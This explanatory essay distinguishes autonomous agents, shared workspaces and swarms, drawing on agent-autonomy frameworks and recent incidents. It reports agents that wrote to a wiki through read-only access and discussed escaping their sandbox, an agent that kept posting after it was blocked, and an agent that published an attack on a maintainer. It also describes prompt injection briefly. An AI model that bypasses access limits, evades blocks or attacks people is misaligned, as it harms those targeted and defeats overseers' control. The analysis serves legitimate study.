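# Autonomous AI agent, multi-agent workspace or swarm: what each term means and what evidence justifies it

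## AI agents, runs and shared resources: the background

Writers often use "autonomous AI agent", "multi-agent workspace" and "swarm" to describe the same activity by AI systems on computers and the internet. Suppose AI systems make several hundred edits to a public wiki page in one week. The page's history lists the edits, their times, the account names and perhaps some network addresses. Any of the three terms could fit that list, although each implies something different about what produced it.

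Attributing the edits to an autonomous agent means claiming that one system chose the page, or at least chose what to write there, and kept coming back without a person deciding on each edit. If so, the edits should stop when that system is shut down. "Multi-agent workspace" means that several systems read the page as well as editing it, and that what they read changed what they did next. In that case, wiping the page should change the edits that follow. "Swarm", in its strict sense, means that many systems took part and that their edits add up to a pattern or result, which came from the systems reacting to one another without anyone assigning the work.

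All three explanations have to fit the evidence better than a more ordinary one does. The page may have been in the news, and several hundred people may each have asked an assistant to correct it, with no assistant responding to the others.

Something close to this example happened on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the foundation had found agents from the AI company OpenAI trying to edit Wikipedia pages, in some cases to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation concluded that the notes "did not appear to turn into coordination", although several agents leaving notes in a public tool looks much like a shared workspace.

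### Models, runs and agents

A *model* is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers. It takes in text (and often images) and produces text. On its own, it does nothing between requests and keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything meant to influence its answer must be in the *context*, the material it receives with the request: instructions, the user's question, the steps so far and any web pages already fetched.

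A model needs a layer of ordinary software, which engineers call the *harness*, to do something like edit a wiki. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM (large language model) as an LLM plus a harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and a list of *tools*, which are operations the model may request, such as fetching a page or running code. To edit a wiki page, the model writes out some reasoning and then a request to fetch the page. The harness carries out the request, adds the page's text to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes a request to submit an edit, and the harness submits it and adds the wiki's reply to the context. This loop continues, without a person having to prompt each step, until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or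 steps.

An *agent* is this combination of model and harness when it chooses and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. The textbook's definition also requires that agents use feedback from their actions to adapt how they act. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. The model's name alone therefore explains little about an incident, because the same model in another harness may have no way to write to the web.

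A *run* is one continuous execution of a model on a task, with its own context and tools. In Anthropic's guide, a *trial* is a run that serves as a test. Its *transcript* is the complete record of the run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and its *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

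The edits on the wiki page are outcomes. Whoever ran the agents has the transcripts, which contain most of the evidence needed to settle a disagreement over labels: where the task came from, whether an agent read the earlier edits before writing its own, and whether it was following another agent's instruction. Transcripts include the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. This is good but not conclusive evidence of why an agent did something, since a model can omit things that affected its answer. Outsiders seldom see this reasoning. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026) studied some 18,000 posts that OpenAI agents had left on a German wiki and related sites. They could read the posts but not the chain of thought, which stayed inside OpenAI.

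Developers often confine a run to a *sandbox*, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and websites the run can reach. These limits also affect whether runs can influence one another, because two sandboxed runs can exchange information only if both can reach something outside their sandboxes, such as a wiki. In the German case, the researchers' best guess is that OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it, and that the agents found a way to write through their read access.

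### One model, thousands of runs

A company can use one model for thousands of runs at once by loading the same file onto many machines and opening a fresh context for each task. Those runs share the model, and often the harness and the wording of the task, but no run has access to another's context unless something connects them. Routine testing alone can produce thousands of runs. Anthropic's guide describes test software that runs tasks concurrently, with several trials of each task because a model's output varies between runs. A suite of 500 tasks with eight trials each produces 4,000 runs.

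At that scale rare behaviour becomes likely. The guide includes a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The same formula applies to unwanted behaviour. If one run in a thousand tries to edit a particular wiki, 4,000 runs will include four such attempts on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%. The wiki's owner may well see four visitors from one company, writing in the same style and perhaps on the same page, that had no contact with each other. They resemble one another because they run on the same neural network with similar instructions. The formula no longer holds if one agent's edit makes another agent's edit more likely, and anyone who describes the wiki as a shared workspace is claiming that something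 like this happened.

### One request or a standing job

Many agent runs finish within minutes. For example, a user might ask a browser assistant to summarise a Wikipedia article or find a laptop case on Amazon (both examples come from Anthropic's guide). The agent opens some pages and gives its answer, and the run ends. Unless the product saves something from that run, the next one starts with no information from it.

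Other agents are persistent. OpenClaw is a program that keeps agents working in the background. Its documentation page *Automation* describes a scheduler that stores jobs and starts the agent when each one is due, for instance to check an inbox every 30 minutes or send a report at nine in the morning. Outside events, such as the arrival of an email, can also start a run. "Standing orders", kept in files and loaded automatically into every session, give the agent lasting authority over defined programs of work. The agent can also launch sub-agents and wait for their results. A persistent agent is therefore a series of separate runs. The files, schedule and accounts carry over between them, and the model itself does not change.

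A long single job can be pieced together in the same way. An Anthropic article on hours-long coding work describes passing structured files from one session to the next to carry over context. The resulting system had a planner, a generator and an evaluator, though a customer might reasonably have thought of these three agents as one.

In March 2026, a single persistent agent using the account TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the prose as machine-written, and the account then stated that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. Editors blocked it. Less than a week later, one of them asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for, in case it was still active, and a day later it answered at length. It then posted a complaint there about a human editor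 and, after losing access to that page too, wrote about the affair on its own blog. A browser assistant that had finished its only task could not have kept posting like this, because nothing would have restarted it to read the editor's question.

### First approximations

An *autonomous agent* is, roughly, one that works independently of a given party in a given matter, so a claim of autonomy means little unless it specifies both. For example, TomWikiAssist's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026) says that the operator "set a direction and I made the specific choices". This is weak evidence on its own, because a model can write a plausible account of its decisions whether or not the account is true. The operator said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its time on Wikipedia, which Gizmodo took as undermining the idea that all of this had happened autonomously. The Wikipedian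 adds that an editor found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code between two attempts to halt it. The agent may therefore have chosen its own wording, had less freedom in deciding to write the blog post, and depended on its operator for the software that kept it running. Theorists of autonomy disagree about which of these should count most.

A *shared workspace* is a medium that several agents can read and write, and whose contents affect what they do next. A wiki page, a folder of files or a server that stores software packages can be one. The second condition is harder to meet. If hundreds of agents write to a page that none of them reads, the page is not a shared workspace, because its contents don't affect what they do.

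Strictly defined, a *swarm* is a group of many agents whose collective behaviour arises from local interaction without central direction. "Local" means that each agent responds to what it happens to meet, such as a message or a neighbour's half-finished work, and needs no plan for the whole group. Everyday usage is looser. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) uses the word for thousands of AI "voices" that a single operator deploys to sway public opinion. These would not meet the strict definition if the operator decided what they did. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), applied the word to roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that, by its account, divided up the tasks in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

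Autonomy is a relation between an agent and somebody else, while "swarm" describes how a group is organised. Either can be present without the other, so the three terms don't form a single scale from one agent, through a few sharing a page, to a swarm beyond anyone's control. For example, fifty agents could repair the broken links on a wiki, each marking the pages it has checked and skipping those already marked. The marks would divide the work without anyone assigning pages. If a person approved every edit before it went live and could stop any agent at will, this would be a swarm of closely supervised agents. TomWikiAssist had far more latitude than any of these agents would have, and it belonged to no group. A planner, a generator and an evaluator that pass files to one another, in roles an engineer set beforehand, have a workspace but are not a swarm.

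### What turns on the label

The label affects whom people hold responsible, what they try to stop and what they count. If one agent made the edits, there is one operator to look for, although The Wikipedian points out that an agent may disclose its operator's name or make one up. If agents from one company acted on each other's messages, no single user's request explains the result, and attention shifts to the company that ran them. Greig reports that senators of both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause. To stop a lone agent, it is enough to end its runs and cancel whatever would start new ones. In a shared workspace, the messages remain and may set off the next agent that reads them, so somebody also has to monitor and clean up the workspace. A strict swarm has no leader whose removal would end it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked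 a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes colluding swarms as harder to watch for and switch off than one superintelligent system. On counts, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* cites Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 edits and the researchers' figures of about 17,000 on the main wiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names that the agents chose for themselves. None of these figures is the number of agents, because one agent can post many times and under several names, and two agents can pick the same name.

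## Four views of what makes an agent autonomous

Writers on AI use "autonomous" in at least four senses. They may mean that an agent works without someone directing each step, that it leaves its user little to do, that it is independent of a particular party in a particular matter, or that it has its own goals. So two people can agree on what an agent did but disagree about whether it was autonomous.

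As a test case, suppose somebody tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from London to Lisbon on Friday. The agent compares fares on several websites, chooses one and pays. Such requests are already ordinary. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists booking travel and buying tickets among the uses of AI-enhanced browsers.

### Working without step-by-step intervention

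In the mid-1990s, researchers working on agents had to explain how an agent differed from any other program. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense is autonomous, meaning it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its actions and internal state. It also communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds concepts we normally apply to people, such as belief and intention.

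Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and senses and acts on it over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. They accepted that a thermostat meets these conditions, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. A payroll program doesn't, because its output doesn't normally affect its later input. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

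A script that compresses old files at two o'clock every night is harder to classify. Its work affects what it finds the next night, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent only because it runs in separate bursts. Yet one of their examples of an agent is Sumpy, a program that compresses files, backs them up and sleeps when the computer is busy. If a programmer rewrote the nightly script to keep running and wait for two o'clock, it would apparently become an agent while doing exactly the same work. Franklin and Graesser saw a version of this problem in a definition from IBM, and asked whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would count. The same question now arises for persistent agents like those that run on OpenClaw, which also work in separate bursts.

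European law sets an even lower bar for autonomy. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a system as independent enough even if a person supplies its inputs by hand, as long as it produces the output by itself. They exclude only systems that work entirely under manual control.

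Read this way, the thermostat and the nightly script both have enough autonomy. They fall outside the Act for another reason: an AI system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. (The Commission also describes inference as key to bringing about a system's autonomy, so one could argue that the thermostat fails on both counts.)

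One advantage of this broad sense is that an outsider can apply it by checking whether somebody directed the individual steps, without knowing the agent's reasons. It also leaves regulators with few gaps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an AI agent meets every element of the AI Act's definition, whether a person must confirm each action or nobody confirms any. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents but its existing definitions cover them.

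The drawback is that we learn very little from hearing that an agent is autonomous if the word covers both a thermostat and an agent that writes software all night. Even a low threshold is not always clear. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the guidelines that the Commission had published by February 2025.

Franklin and Graesser conceded that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful by itself. They meant it as a base to which people could add requirements, such as the ability to learn, for particular purposes. EU law is somewhat similar. Most AI systems face no duties under the AI Act, and the Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy can be decisive in its decisions to designate models as posing a systemic risk.

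Wooldridge and Jennings instead suggest reserving "agent" for systems whose simplest description involves beliefs, desires and the like. They quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to. The description "does not buy us anything", though, because we already understand the switch mechanically. Their test excludes the thermostat and the nightly script but admits the flight agent, since "it is looking for the cheapest fare" is a much better short account of its behaviour than any list of its clicks. However, they acknowledge that we rely less on such descriptions the more we know about a system, so whether something is an agent depends partly on how much the observer knows about it.

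### The role left to the user

Agents that work without step-by-step direction differ widely in how much they leave people to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The paper illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

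| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the work | Edits the plan, does some tasks and can take over the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes |
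| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or consent for a specified action | Supplies what is missing and accepts or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report and works around any obstacle | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Neighbouring levels can look similar. For example, an agent at level 3 or level 4 may contact the user about the format of the final report. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent has already chosen a format and asks only for confirmation.

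Feng and colleagues mainly claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from the agent's capability. In support, they keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level of autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

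This is useful for thinking about risk. Some AI companies' safety policies use an agent's ability to complete certain long tasks alone as a warning threshold. Suppose one agent can earn revenue by itself, and another can do so only if its user clicks "approve" once. Such a policy might treat only the first agent as dangerous, although Feng and colleagues point out that the risks are similar.

They propose *autonomy certificates* to show others how much autonomy a developer has chosen to give an agent. A certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would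 run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent or its environment. Developers could also use the certificates when combining agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help, and if its score reaches a threshold *T*, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while playing a more active role each time (approver, then consultant, and so on), and the agent's level is the one at which it reaches *T*. But the result then depends on the agent's capability as well as on the role its design gives the user. For example, an agent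 that never consults anybody and gets half its tasks wrong is at level 5 by definition, since its design leaves the user no role. In the test, it would fail the unaided round, and it might never reach *T* because it never asks for help. If the developer swapped in a better model and changed nothing else, the test could place it at level 5.

This is a flaw in the proposed test more than in the definition. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and claim only that developers can still choose how autonomous an agent is once its capability is fixed. A tester could also record how much involvement an agent requests and permits, regardless of how good its work is, and this would arguably suit a certificate better.

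People and agents that don't behave as designed are harder to deal with. A user who approves everything without reading it is an observer in practice, and Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among their open questions. Agents can also depart from the design. If OpenAI did intend the agents on the German wiki only to read the internet, a level based on that design would not have covered what they wrote there.

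### Autonomy from whom, and in what

An employee may be free to decide how to write a report but not what it is about, and may need the IT department's help to open the files. Asking only whether this employee is autonomous is too vague. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist whom Wooldridge and Jennings cite for their condition on autonomy, argued in the 1990s that autonomy is always a relation in which X is autonomous from Y with respect to Z. Y can be another agent or the environment, and Z can be a goal or a resource that X needs to reach it. If X is not autonomous from Y with respect to Z, it depends on Y for Z.

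Castelfranchi also distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. The flight agent has executive autonomy from its user in choosing which websites to search, but no motivational autonomy from the user regarding the trip. It also depends on a bank to accept the payment.

The definitions based on intervention and on the user's role both fit this pattern. Wooldridge and Jennings focus on independence from everybody in carrying out individual steps, while Feng and colleagues focus on independence from the user in decisions that come up during a task. The relational definition is better for describing incidents like TomWikiAssist's because it doesn't specify in advance which party or which matter counts.

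Engineers have also divided autonomy into parts because independence is easier to achieve on easy jobs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that assesses robots and uncrewed vehicles on three axes, which are mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from human help. A vehicle that crosses an empty car park unaided does not necessarily rank above one that crosses rough country with occasional instructions.

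Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate independence from difficulty. They define autonomy, one of their four dimensions of agency, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their scale, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, runs from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.5, it performs every task without oversight. The other three dimensions are efficacy (how far the agent can change its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its abilities.

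These frameworks differ on whether a harder task makes an agent more autonomous. A difficult mission counts towards autonomy in ALFUS. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record it under goal complexity, and Feng and colleagues would leave it out of the autonomy level. "Highly autonomous" may well mean different things across the three frameworks.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, turned the four dimensions into an entry test for a catalogue of 30 widely used products, which they chose from 95 candidates. Each product had to meet a minimum on every dimension:

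- For autonomy, it had to reach at least Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3.
- For goal complexity, it had to make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level request.
- For interaction with its environment, it needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
- For generality, it had to cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

A thermostat does not meet the criteria for goals, tools or generality, however long it runs unattended. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2, but the match is rather loose, because a system at A.3 does most of the work alone, while a collaborator at level 2 may do half of it.

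They found that simple chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. The products that businesses use to build their own agents are harder to rate. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, operates at levels 1 to 3 while a person sets up an agent and makes most of the decisions. The finished agent can run at level 5 whenever a change in the data triggers it. The product has no single level because its autonomy depends on the stage of the work and on which decisions one considers.

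Someone who wants to know whether an agent is autonomous may find this evasive. It also seems open to abuse, since almost any agent is independent of someone in some respect, and a company or journalist could pick whichever relation suits their story. Combining the dimensions also involves fairly arbitrary choices. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scores, an agent with limited powers over physical objects ranks equal to one with greater powers that must act through people. They admit that the weightings may need adjusting.

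Still, a claim of autonomy is easier to check if it names whom the agent is autonomous from and in what matter. Evidence could show that an agent was not "autonomous from its user in its choice of airline", but it is hard to know what would refute "autonomous" by itself. People who need a yes or no can set a minimum on each dimension, as Staufer and colleagues did. Their threshold of three tool calls is arbitrary but explicit. Levels can also show where to expect more caution. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 products have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of those 13 have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

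### Goals of its own

None of these definitions requires an agent to come up with its own goal. Franklin and Graesser wrote that an agent pursues "its own agenda", but they explicitly included goals that somebody else had designed into it. Staufer and colleagues state in a footnote that they use autonomy to mean automation without a human in the loop, "rather than independent volition".

The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who published a formal theory of agency in the 1990s, define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In their theory, an agent is anything that serves a goal, even if the goal belongs to somebody else. An autonomous agent must also have motivations, meaning desires or preferences from which it generates its own goals. A robot that fetches a box because somebody ordered it to is therefore an agent, but not an autonomous one. It would be autonomous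 if it decided to fetch the box because it had a standing preference for keeping its shelves full.

Many philosophers ask for more than this. They understand autonomy as self-government, which involves some control over one's own motives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe one such view, which they trace to Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, using the example of eating. A dog might eat whenever it is hungry, while a person can wonder why they eat under stress, decide that they shouldn't, and adopt a policy of eating differently. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, notes that philosophers have offered a wide range of competing accounts of how autonomous agents relate to their own desires and values. Barandiaran, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, looks to biology instead and favours a "deeper sense" of autonomy as self-maintenance. A bacterium meets that standard,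 but having a very good battery isn't enough for a robot to meet it.

Most language-model agents fail all of these tests. Their goal comes from a prompt, and usually nothing continues to pursue it after the run ends. A persistent agent runs for longer, but its owner typically wrote its standing instructions. Agents do set subgoals, such as opening an airline account to buy a ticket. These subgoals give the agent executive autonomy, because it adopts them only as a means to the task it received.

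A word for this stricter sense would be useful because people who hear that an AI system autonomously attacked a company may well think the attack was the system's idea. A person or organisation that assigned the goal can be questioned about it, but if the agent generated the goal, the people who gave it other work may have had no way to foresee what it would do.

An assigned goal may not rule out autonomy, because human goals also have outside origins. Evolution gave us hunger, our parents and schools gave us many of our ambitions, and employers give us tasks every day. Franklin and Graesser treat evolved drives and designed-in goals alike. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, it seems that nobody would be autonomous. Anyone who accepts goals that come from an upbringing but rejects goals that come from a prompt has to explain the difference.

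The usual answer is to look at what an agent can do with a goal once it has one. A travel agency clerk who receives the same instruction to buy the cheapest flight to Lisbon also has an assigned goal. But the clerk accepted the job for reasons such as needing a salary, can weigh the instruction against other things that matter to them, and could resign. Castelfranchi similarly held that an autonomous agent can adopt somebody else's goal, as long as it does so to serve a goal of its own. The flight agent appears to have no other goal for the purchase to serve.

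This reply works well for simple agents but less well for some language models. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, so a model may have dispositions that conflict with its instructions. Those dispositions come from training, though, which reopens the argument about origins. On Frankfurt's view, the model would need to examine the dispositions it got from training and be able to govern them, and it is hard to see how a flight agent could do that in a run of a few minutes with a fixed model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for systems that generate their own goals "in an unbounded way", but they put them at the top of the scale for goal complexity, not the one for autonomy.

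Much of the dispute goes away if we specify whom the agent is autonomous from and in what respect. An agent with an assigned goal isn't autonomous in that goal from whoever assigned it, but it can still be autonomous in its choice of methods, or from anybody else. There is still a real disagreement about whether a machine could ever have its own goals in the way the clerk does, and evidence about what an agent did on a website is unlikely to resolve it.

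### The flight to Lisbon

Whether the flight agent counts as autonomous depends on details that the original request left out. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval at steps like checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds autonomously once the user has started it. Wooldridge and Jennings imagined another kind of assistant in 1995. When an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted its owner's paper, the assistant looks into travel arrangements without being asked and presents the cheapest and most convenient options, but it buys nothing.

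| Meaning of "autonomous" | Asks before paying | Pays without asking | Searches unprompted, buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without step-by-step intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the user a small role | Level 4 | Level 5, if the user cannot intervene | No clear level, as nobody made a request |
| Is independent of the user in a given matter | In choosing the fare, but not in paying or in the goal | In choosing the fare and paying, but not in the goal | In starting the search, but not in buying |
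| Has goals of its own | No | No | Possibly |

The 1995 assistant causes the most disagreement, even though it spends no money. Luck and d'Inverno could count it as autonomous if it had a standing motivation, such as keeping its owner's travel organised, and generated the search from that. Anyone who requires self-government would still not count it as autonomous, because it cannot reconsider the motivation.

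Restoring the approval step makes a large practical difference because it may save the user from paying for the wrong flight, but it does not change whether the agent works without step-by-step intervention or has its own goals. Limiting the agent to booking flights would disqualify it from the AI Agent Index, which excludes narrow tools, but its user would still be only an observer if it bought every ticket without asking.

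Suppose instead that the agent buys a flight that costs £15 more than the cheapest one, because the cheapest involves a night in an airport. The user's role hasn't changed, so the level of autonomy hasn't either. But the agent has taken some freedom in interpreting the request. This is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own, since most people who ask for the cheapest flight would probably agree with the choice. It would be more worrying if the agent kept buying tickets to Lisbon after the user had one, although a software fault would be a more likely explanation.

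The airline would have trouble telling most of these cases apart. It receives a booking and a payment whether or not the user approved the purchase, and it may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied appear to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify their origin. Even a valid signature would show only which product sent the request, not whether anybody had clicked "approve".

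## How launch and supervision affect autonomy

Who started an agent doesn't determine who could see or change what it did. If the flight agent buys its ticket at three in the morning, its user may have typed the request a minute earlier, or may have set up a weekly job in the spring and forgotten about it. In either case, the user may have been following every step or asleep. A person can launch an agent by hand and then ignore it for two days, and an agent that runs on a schedule may still need a person's approval before every click.

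People often confuse how an agent was launched with how closely it was supervised. An agent that started automatically at night sounds more autonomous than one that a person started manually, even if the first had a narrower task and was watched more closely.

### What can start a run

A person's request is the simplest kind of launch. The person knows the run is happening and, at least at first, what it is for.

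The person who wrote the prompt may be away when a scheduled run starts. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, describes jobs that run even when the user's laptop is closed. A *heartbeat* is a repeated wake-up signal with no particular job attached. OpenClaw sends one every 30 minutes by default so that the agent can check whether anything needs attention. At each heartbeat the agent has to decide whether to do anything, while a scheduled job such as a nightly report leaves it little to decide.

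When an outside event starts a run, whoever causes the event may not know that the agent exists. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool detects too many errors in a program and starts an agent, which looks for the cause and drafts a fix. The alert's text reaches Claude labeled as untrusted data, and Claude is not supposed to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt allows that. So the person who wrote the prompt decides what the agent tries to do, even though the alert determines when it runs.

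When one agent launches another, it also writes the second agent's prompt. The second agent gets the person's goal only in the first agent's words and may never have contact with a person.

Finally, an agent can restart itself. In Claude Code's "self-paced" loops, which Anthropic describes in a separate guide, the agent ends each round by scheduling its next wake-up or cancelling the loop. If the agent does neither, the software wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if it still doesn't schedule another wake-up. The agent controls how long the loop runs, although somebody else started it.

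All these launches lead back to a person who wrote the schedule, connected the alarm or started the first agent. The launches differ in how long ago the person did this and how much they specified.

### What people can do about a run

Supervision also comes in several kinds. An easy way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

| Kind of supervision | If the supervisor does nothing | What the supervisor can still prevent |
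|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The agent waits | Any step |
| Veto | The step goes ahead when the time for objections runs out | Any step they object to in time |
| Monitoring with power to stop | The agent carries on | Whatever it has not yet done |
| Review afterwards | The run has already finished | Future runs, and any effects they can reverse |
| None | The agent carries on | Nothing, unless somebody happens to notice the effects |

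Approval and veto have opposite effects when a supervisor doesn't act, though they can look much the same in a company's policy. Suppose an agent drafts replies to customers overnight and the manager is ill the next morning. If the manager must approve the replies, none are sent, but if the manager only has until nine to veto them, they all go out.

People sometimes supervise an agent much less closely than they say they do. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh rejected the change on the library's behalf, and the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh investigated and wrote a series of posts about it on The Shamblog. One of them, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes an account from the agent's anonymous operator, who had set it up on OpenClaw.

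The operator could read the agent's blog, send it messages and shut it down. The agent also reported back when people commented on its code, but the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which handed the decision back to the agent. The operator claimed not to have seen the post about Shambaugh before it went up. The agent ran for another six days after that.

Approving an agent's actions without checking them is not meaningful supervision. Approval can also fail because the supervisor sees too little. Someone who approves "run the tests" may not know that the test script also uploads files. The power to stop an agent is of little use if the agent finishes before anyone looks. An agent does not seem truly independent of a person who could switch it off at any time, provided that person would notice a problem and act on it. But the operator's power to stop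 the agent MJ Rathbun apparently had little effect on what it wrote.

Under Anthropic's rules for scheduled tasks, Claude carries out a saved prompt that starts a run as its assignment, but the prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for particular actions during the run. A person who scheduled a task in March has therefore not agreed to every step the agent takes in June.

### Is an agent just a tool of whoever launched it?

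Some people would say that a person who launches an agent causes whatever it does afterward, because the launcher chose the goal, the model, the accounts and the permissions, and nothing would have happened otherwise. They would add that a delay makes no difference, since a person who sets an alarm clock still causes it to ring eight hours later. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the AI social network Moltbook, takes roughly this view. The agents there follow files in which their owners specify beliefs, personality and posting habits, and the study calls them "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". A harmful post need not reflect any intent of the agent's own, since an owner can write harmful behavior into the files.

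Others point out that a launch usually fixes the goal but leaves the methods and partners open. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, offer the fixes to the projects and blog about its work. If the operator's account is accurate, the agent chose to write about Shambaugh and decided what to write. Similarly, OpenAI launched the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an internal package server in July 2026, but we can't tell from this alone who decided that they would communicate.

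The strength of the tool argument depends on the prompt. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions ranging from "be helpful" to the exact text, place and time of a post. An agent that posts dictated text at a dictated time has almost no autonomy from its owner. An owner who writes only "be helpful" decides very little of what the agent posts.

The tool argument is too broad to serve as a general rule. Every agent discussed so far has a human launch somewhere in its history, so under that rule none of them could be autonomous in anything, and we would need a new word to distinguish MJ Rathbun from a printer.

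I suspect the argument appeals to people largely because they worry about responsibility, and calling an agent autonomous can sound like excusing its operator.

Employers are responsible for much of what their employees do at work, including what they decide for themselves. Similarly, an operator who tells an agent to handle its own correspondence may be responsible for the result because the operator gave it that freedom.

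### Why disobedience proves little

An agent's failure to follow an instruction is not good evidence of autonomy by itself, because an ordinary malfunction can cause it. A thermostat with a stuck switch also heats a room past the set temperature. An agent can fail in a similar way if, for instance, its harness drops an early instruction from the context to make room for newer material.

Instructions can also conflict. MJ Rathbun's standing instructions, which the operator shared with Shambaugh, told it not to be an asshole, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let humans or AI bully it. The blog post broke the first instruction, but one could read it as a rather literal attempt to follow the other two.

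An agent that disobeys its user may be following someone else's orders. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places commands in a web page or message that the agent will read. If the agent then obeys a command to send its user's files to the attacker, its handling of those files has become independent of the user but dependent on the attacker.

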